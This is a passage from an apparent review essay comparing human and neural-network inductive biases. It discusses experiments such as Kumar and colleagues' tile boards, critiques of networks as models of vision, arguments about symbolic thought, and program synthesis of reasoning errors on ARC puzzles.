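More data did not solve the problem. The LSTM that read numbers as bits was the most accurate network on familiar divisors. When it received a noisy value for every whole number from 0 to 99, its error was 0.018 on those divisors but 112.8 on an unfamiliar one. The same kind of network with random starting weights had an error of 37.6 after one step and 21.8 after ten. Bencomo and colleagues found that a meta-trained LSTM fitted curves resembling the familiar functions even when the data clearly supported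 another one. It behaved like a learner with a very low prior on the right hypothesis. However, it took only one training step, and more steps might have corrected it.

### Boards that people find simple

Changing the training objective can also make a network more or less like people. *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022) tested this with patterns of red and white tiles on 4-by-4 boards. Kumar, Correa and colleagues collected the patterns from 272 people using Gibbs Sampling with People. Each person saw a board with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board fit "a very simple rule". The next person saw the result with a different tile covered. They ran 100 of these chains and kept the 500 most common boards.

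They also needed control boards that had similar statistics but did not come from people. They trained a small network to predict a covered tile from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy on people's boards. The network then started from random boards and filled in one tile at a time. The control boards averaged 7.4 red tiles and people's boards averaged 8.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random boards look unlike the ones the network trained on, so its own bias probably influenced how it completed them.

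The boards then became a game. A player starts with one red tile showing and tries to uncover all the others while uncovering as few white tiles as possible. Some boards are harder than others, so Kumar and colleagues compared each player with a simple strategy that uncovers random neighbours of known red tiles:

z = (white tiles uncovered − strategy's average) / strategy's standard deviation

If the strategy uncovers four white tiles on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, a player who uncovers one has a score of −2. Lower scores are better.

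People did better on people's boards than on the control boards. A network trained by reinforcement learning showed the opposite pattern, even though it had trained only on people's boards. The researchers then gave other networks an additional objective. While playing, they also had to predict a list of numbers that represented the hidden board. The lists came from several sources:

| What the network also learned to predict | Did better on | p-value |
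|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards | below 0.0001 |
| Descriptions written by people | People's boards | below 0.0001 |
| Automatic lists of red tile positions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
| Programs with reusable routines | People's boards | below 0.0001 |
| Programs without reusable routines | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| The board itself | No significant difference | 0.252 |

The p-values show that chance is unlikely to explain some of the differences, but not how large they are.

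People described the boards using ideas such as lines, shapes and letters. The programs drew each board with basic commands such as "move" and "turn left". In one version, the software that wrote the programs could also save a sequence of commands as a new routine if this shortened its programs overall. In this version, boards with short descriptions tended to have short programs. Without the reusable routines, description length and program length were not significantly correlated.

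Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to abstraction. The comparison between people's descriptions and the automatic ones is good evidence for this, because both kinds of text went through the same language model and both groups of networks had the same training settings. The comparison with the original network is weaker evidence, because the researchers had tuned that network separately, so it also differed in activation function, batch size and several other settings. Another possible explanation is that the language model represented ordinary sentences better than long lists of tile positions.

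### Four claims that a match might support

The networks trained on people's descriptions developed a human-like preference for people's boards. A match like this could support four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Board experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The network and people behave alike on this test | Matching results on a fair test | Supports the claim |
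| The bias is learnable | A network acquires it through training, and controls show which part of the training mattered | Supports the claim for these networks and descriptions |
| People learn it this way | Training that resembles human experience, and experiments that change what people experience | No evidence |
| The mechanisms agree | People and the network respond alike when researchers change something the mechanism depends on | No evidence |

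The most common mistake is to conclude that people learn something the same way a network does because the network can learn it. Training a network on a million labelled photographs might show that a shape bias can be learned, but no child learns from such a collection. Smith and colleagues' experiment teaching names to 17-month-olds is better evidence about people, because it changed the children's experience and measured the effect on how they learned new words.

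People and neural networks can also behave alike while using different mechanisms. In the experiment with rings of pictures and digits, for example, people and transformers learned the same rule but applied it differently.

When a network does not match people, the result usually shows only that this architecture, trained in this way on these data, was not enough to produce a match. A different result with other data or starting weights would not contradict it.

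### The case against networks as models of human vision

Bowers and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that the mechanisms match. They object that benchmarks such as Brain-Score average over changes in size, position and style, so a high score does not show which image features produced the match. Their analogy is a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock although the two work in completely different ways.

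A stronger argument comes from an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, which Bowers and colleagues describe. The experimenters added to each photograph a small patch of pixels whose position revealed the category of the object. A network learned to classify the photographs by the patch. The experimenters then calculated how different each pair of images was for the network and for neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, and correlated the two sets of differences. For some patch positions, the correlation was as high as for networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs. A network could therefore score well on this measure while identifying objects in a way that no monkey would.

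Benchmark rankings can also be unstable. One network scored 0.783 on one of Brain-Score's tests of early visual cortex, which put it in the top ten, but 0.245 on another, where it ranked below 110th.

These examples are convincing evidence that good predictions do not establish a shared mechanism. Bowers and colleagues go further and claim that deep networks "account for almost no results from psychological research". That claim is harder to defend now. Networks have since shown surprise when hidden objects disappear, and earlier work had found closure in networks trained on natural images. Both results came from controlled experiments of the kind Bowers and colleagues recommend. Many of the human findings still lack a good network model, but the claim does not hold for every kind of network and training.

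The replies mostly accept the criticism but disagree about the solution. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) agrees that successful models must explain experiments designed to test hypotheses, but says they should also explain observational data. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that the mismatch between human and network strategies worsens as networks become larger and more accurate, and proposes ways to build better models. Slagter (2023) argues that researchers should stop feeding images to blank-slate networks and treat perception as an active process that expectations help guide.

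In a commentary published with the article by Bowers and colleagues, Summerfield and Thompson attribute networks' failures to the tasks they are trained on. Animals recognize objects to understand scenes and act on them, while an image classifier only has to find the right label by any means that works. They compare networks' failures with those of patients who have damage to brain areas that represent space, some of whom cannot combine an object's parts into a whole. They propose keeping deep networks but adding a pathway that represents where things are and training on a wider range of problems. One could test this proposal by adding the pathway alone, changing the training alone, and then doing both.

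Another commentary, by Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan, warns that a model can fit human data too well. Suppose the same people take a test twice. If their two sets of answers have a correlation of r, and a model's predictions have a correlation of m with the first set, then the model's correlation with the second set is at most

rm + √((1 − r²)(1 − m²))

If r is 0.6 and m is 0.95, the limit is 0.82. Some of the model's fit to the first set must then come from chance features of that session. A larger network cannot remove this limit, so once several models fit about equally well, researchers need another way to choose between them.

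The wider argument for human structure is that people think in something like a language, with symbols that combine according to rules. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) cite Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) among those who extend this idea even to vision. Griffiths and colleagues also note that such explanations were partly motivated by the failures of networks trained from scratch, which often could not recombine familiar parts or relied on superficial cues. Those failures support the argument only as long as no network without built-in symbols succeeds, though a success would not show that people lack a language of thought.

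### The case that networks undercut arguments for symbols

Griffiths and colleagues argue that several human abilities are no longer good evidence that people's minds run on symbols, because neural networks now have them too. Language models combine ideas that probably never appeared together in their training, such as a proof about prime numbers in the style of Shakespeare. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. With meta-learning, small networks can acquire priors that once seemed to require explicit rules.

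The conclusion applies to only one level of explanation. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the steps and representations it uses (the algorithmic level) and its physical parts (the implementation level). In the case of flight, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers and muscles explain how a particular bird flies. Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems still describe the problems people solve, and question only whether symbols also describe the steps.

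They also concede that modern networks show these human-like abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, including human language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on child-sized amounts of text or on headcam video do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. The success of language models therefore supports the claim that these abilities can be learned from such data, but gives little support to the claim that people learn them this way.

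A defender of symbols could fairly object that people had to invent language and mathematics before anyone could learn from them. But the work on iterated learning showed that regular structure can build up over generations from weak biases, so the inventors need not have started with all of it. Children also learn from the symbolic systems around them, especially at school. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of the same network on equal amounts of text, one with code and formal mathematics and one without, and see which abilities the second lacks.

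The argument also depends on what happens inside the networks. If a network's learned weights implement a symbolic system, its success is not evidence against symbols at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues describe evidence for and against such systems. Some attention heads copy items almost regardless of their content, much as a symbolic program would. Researchers have also found a group of heads that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ..." with the right name. But the group stops working after small changes in the sentence's grammar, where a general rule should still work. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between these extremes, and they leave open how far similar behaviour requires similar mechanisms.

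### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for symbolic descriptions of the mistakes that people and language models made on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

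The researchers first removed wrong answers that were near misses or copied grids, since these probably came from slips rather than wrong rules. For each remaining wrong answer, they started from a program that solved the puzzle correctly, and a language model suggested changes to at most eight of its lines. They kept the altered program only if running it produced the same wrong answer, though up to two cells could differ on larger grids.

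On the puzzles with solutions written by people, this method reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong answers. It reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of the wrong answers from two language models that reason at length before answering, one of which was tested at three levels of effort.

The programs that reproduced people's errors were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5.2% for programs that the same method produced from correct answers. Programs that reproduced the models' errors were also shorter, especially for less accurate models. The most common error for both people and models was using the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red, but many people recoloured the rightmost shape, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

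However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model versions. Three of the four versions were the same model at different levels of effort, which probably raised the correlations between versions.

These results mainly concern whether people and models behave alike, and the answer depends on the measure. They make similar kinds of mistakes but find different puzzles hard. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both may settle for a rule that is good enough, and that the two may have different inductive biases. The researchers acknowledge that their method identifies a rule someone may have used but doesn't model how that person arrived at it.

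The method also has limits as a description of behaviour. More than one program often reproduced the same answer. The edits could replace or remove lines but not add them, so the method is likely to miss people who invented a rule more complicated than the correct one. About half of people's wrong answers had no matching program.

The study is weak evidence that people reason with symbols. The language models are neural networks, yet short programs reproduced their wrong answers about as often as people's, or more often. A program can therefore describe an answer well even when the system that produced the answer has no built-in symbols.
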